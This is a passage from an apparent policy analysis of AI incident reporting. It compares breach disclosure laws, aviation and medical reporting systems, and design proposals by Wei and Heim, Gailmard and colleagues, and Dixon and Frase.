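Kesari's finding on regulators is the most relevant to AI because it suggests that an authority able to investigate can achieve more than publicity. But states that require notice to regulators may also differ in other ways, such as having more active attorneys general. Vaaler and Greenwood also compared types of law and found none that worked. The evidence therefore supports a modest causal effect in some states and periods, but not a dependable one.

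### Why publicity is often a weak punishment

Breach laws were meant to work partly by making companies fear losing customers. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, after hackers stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. They compared 188 shops that had a Lowe's, its main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen further at the shops near a Lowe's, where switching was easy.

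They found no such difference in the ten weeks or so after the disclosure. Their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%, but their estimate for customer visits is much more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study covers only one breach and debit card purchases through one bank, so it casts doubt on the threat of lost customers but doesn't disprove it.

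Other disclosure rules have had stronger effects. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study in which restaurants' inspection scores improved and food-borne illness fell after their hygiene quality was published. Diners can easily act on this information by choosing a cleaner restaurant. The paper also cites research on a federal law that requires companies to disclose toxic emissions. The firms whose share prices fell most after the first disclosures later cut their emissions the most, though this may be because the worst polluters had the most to cut.

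AI incidents will often resemble the Home Depot case more than the restaurants. An employer may not know which model its hiring tool runs on, and an applicant cannot choose it. Customers cannot put much pressure on a developer they have never heard of, although publishing reports has other benefits.

Disclosure laws can also have unintended effects. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that firms in states with stricter laws, and those at higher risk of a breach, spent more on cybersecurity. But company insiders also made larger profits from selling shares after states introduced disclosure duties, especially at firms that had not increased their spending. Several AI developers also have shareholders, so drafters of an AI reporting law should assume that knowledge of a serious incident is valuable to insiders before it becomes public.

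### Design choices drawn from these systems

Wei and Heim, Gailmard and colleagues, and Dixon and Frase studied older reporting systems. They all recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reporting for AI, though they emphasise different things.

| Design choice | Wei and Heim | Gailmard and colleagues | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | Clear thresholds, mainly for grave harm | A short list of severe events at first, with regular reviews | A national minimum standard across industries |
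| Voluntary reports | Separate channels for different groups, including for near misses | Less severe harms, from users and firms that build on a model | Events outside the legal duty, plus a channel for the public |
| Recipient | A regulator for accountability, another body for learning | Existing agencies, with central coordination | An independent outside body |
| Protection for those who report | Confidentiality and limits on liability | A safe harbour for prompt, honest reports | Not a main concern |
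| After the report | Investigation and sharing between systems | Sharing between agencies, and some public access to data | An independent board to find root causes |

The main disagreement is whether to extend existing systems. Gailmard and colleagues would send reports of AI failures in medical devices to the FDA and those in aviation to ASRS, which avoids building a new agency for each industry. Dixon and Frase worry that separate systems would produce data that nobody can combine, as happened with medical errors. American cybersecurity gives their concern some support, since Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 incident reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

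A common form would address much of this concern without taking work away from specialist agencies. A hospital could report to the FDA as it does now, but name the underlying model in a standard field so that a central office could match its report with a bank's report on the same model. The hospital would need to know which model its supplier uses, so the law would have to require suppliers to disclose it.

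The investigation board Dixon and Frase proposed deserves more attention from legislators than it has received. The NTSB has no power to punish, and companies take part in its investigations partly to get access to its findings. A similar board for AI could examine a few serious incidents a year in depth. It would need a legal right to see logs and test the model, since a developer facing a lawsuit would have good reasons to refuse access.

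### Objections from experience

Fear of liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting incidents. In one survey of health workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. A legislature could offer AI developers the same protection, but it should not extend to the underlying logs. Otherwise a company could keep damaging evidence from a victim by attaching it to a report.

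The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is an imperfect precedent for protecting those who report AI incidents. It mostly shields individuals who admit their own mistakes, while AI laws require companies, some of them very rich, to report. An engineer who reports a colleague's error needs more protection than the company that employs them both.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for faults. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms deliberately keep fewer records when they fear that incident documents will be used in court. Car manufacturers have also taken advantage of vague rules. When the road safety regulator asked about possible defects, some denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problems the regulator had identified.

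Besides a duty to monitor, the best remedy for underreporting is to collect reports from people the companies do not control. In the FAA's wildlife data, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that other sources had also submitted. A second source fills gaps and makes it riskier for a company to withhold a report when it knows someone else may report the same event.

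Any system that invites reports from everyone risks a flood of trivial ones. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors the safety of medical products, began with narrow criteria and expanded as its infrastructure matured. Gailmard and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with regular reviews to add new kinds of failure. California has amended its data breach law several times, for instance to cover biometric data.

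For small firms, being prepared to report is usually a greater burden than filing the report. A ten-person company might go years without a serious incident, but it still needs someone who can recognise one and knows where to report it. If it operates in several states, it may have to compare several definitions of an incident. Gailmard and colleagues suggest adjusting duties to a firm's size and technical skill. A small deployer could send a short notice with the date, the product and the harm, and leave the technical investigation to the model's developer. Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because they may be the only ones who see how a model affects their customers.

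The lack of agency staff is harder to answer. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone was $4 billion. Gailmard and colleagues offer the federal cybersecurity agency as an encouraging example. Under a pilot programme that began in 2022, the agency warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Gailmard and colleagues describe its budget of just under $3 billion as relatively modest, but it is almost 300 times the institute's.

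Outside researchers can do some of the analysis. In 1998, American academics set up RADAR, a project to investigate harmful reactions to medicines. It found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and its findings led to new warnings on labels. Researchers need data to do this work, and California's confidentiality rules would make it difficult for them to get data on AI incidents. A state that can't afford enough analysts should at least give vetted researchers access to the reports.

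### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aviation is a poor guide to who will notice an AI failure. An aircraft's crew usually notices a fault, and everyone involved works in the same industry, whereas a general-purpose model's failures can be scattered across many industries. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of trouble may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and firms that build on the model, none of which can see everything.

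Pesticide reporting may be a better comparison. Wei and Heim describe a network that includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and several federal agencies. It is untidy, but it can link a child's illness in one town to a pesticide that a farmer sprayed in another. AI reporting will probably need a similar variety of sources.

Wei and Heim also doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines do. AI companies compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. A regulator that built the same close relationship with AI developers might end up serving their interests. These are good reasons to rely more on mandatory reporting for AI than aviation does for near misses.

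The causes of AI incidents are also harder to trace. Investigators in other industries can often identify a cracked part or a misread instrument, but a language model may answer the same question safely a hundred times and dangerously once. The cause could lie in the training data, in the instructions that a hospital added, or in a document that the model read during the conversation. Dixon and Frase suggest recording data automatically, as a flight recorder does. Sidhu and colleagues note that current memory systems for AI agents may not preserve enough to reconstruct an incident, and that detailed logs contain users' private information. Even when an investigator finds the cause, the developer may not be able to remove it from the model the way a software company patches a security hole.

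Models also change much faster than aircraft. A lesson about an aircraft can protect passengers for decades, but a developer may have replaced its model before an investigator finishes the report. Incident categories become outdated too. Sidhu and colleagues observe that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a classification based on technology that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Investigators should therefore look for causes that outlast a particular model, such as a test environment with an open internet connection or a warning that never reached anyone in charge.

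AI developers can learn from a report more easily than airlines in one respect, because they can search their stored logs for similar incidents. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. An airline that hears of a near miss cannot replay its past flights to see how often the same thing almost happened. A developer can also often add a safeguard to every copy of a hosted model at once. However, the log search is possible only if the developer kept the logs and someone tells it what to look for.
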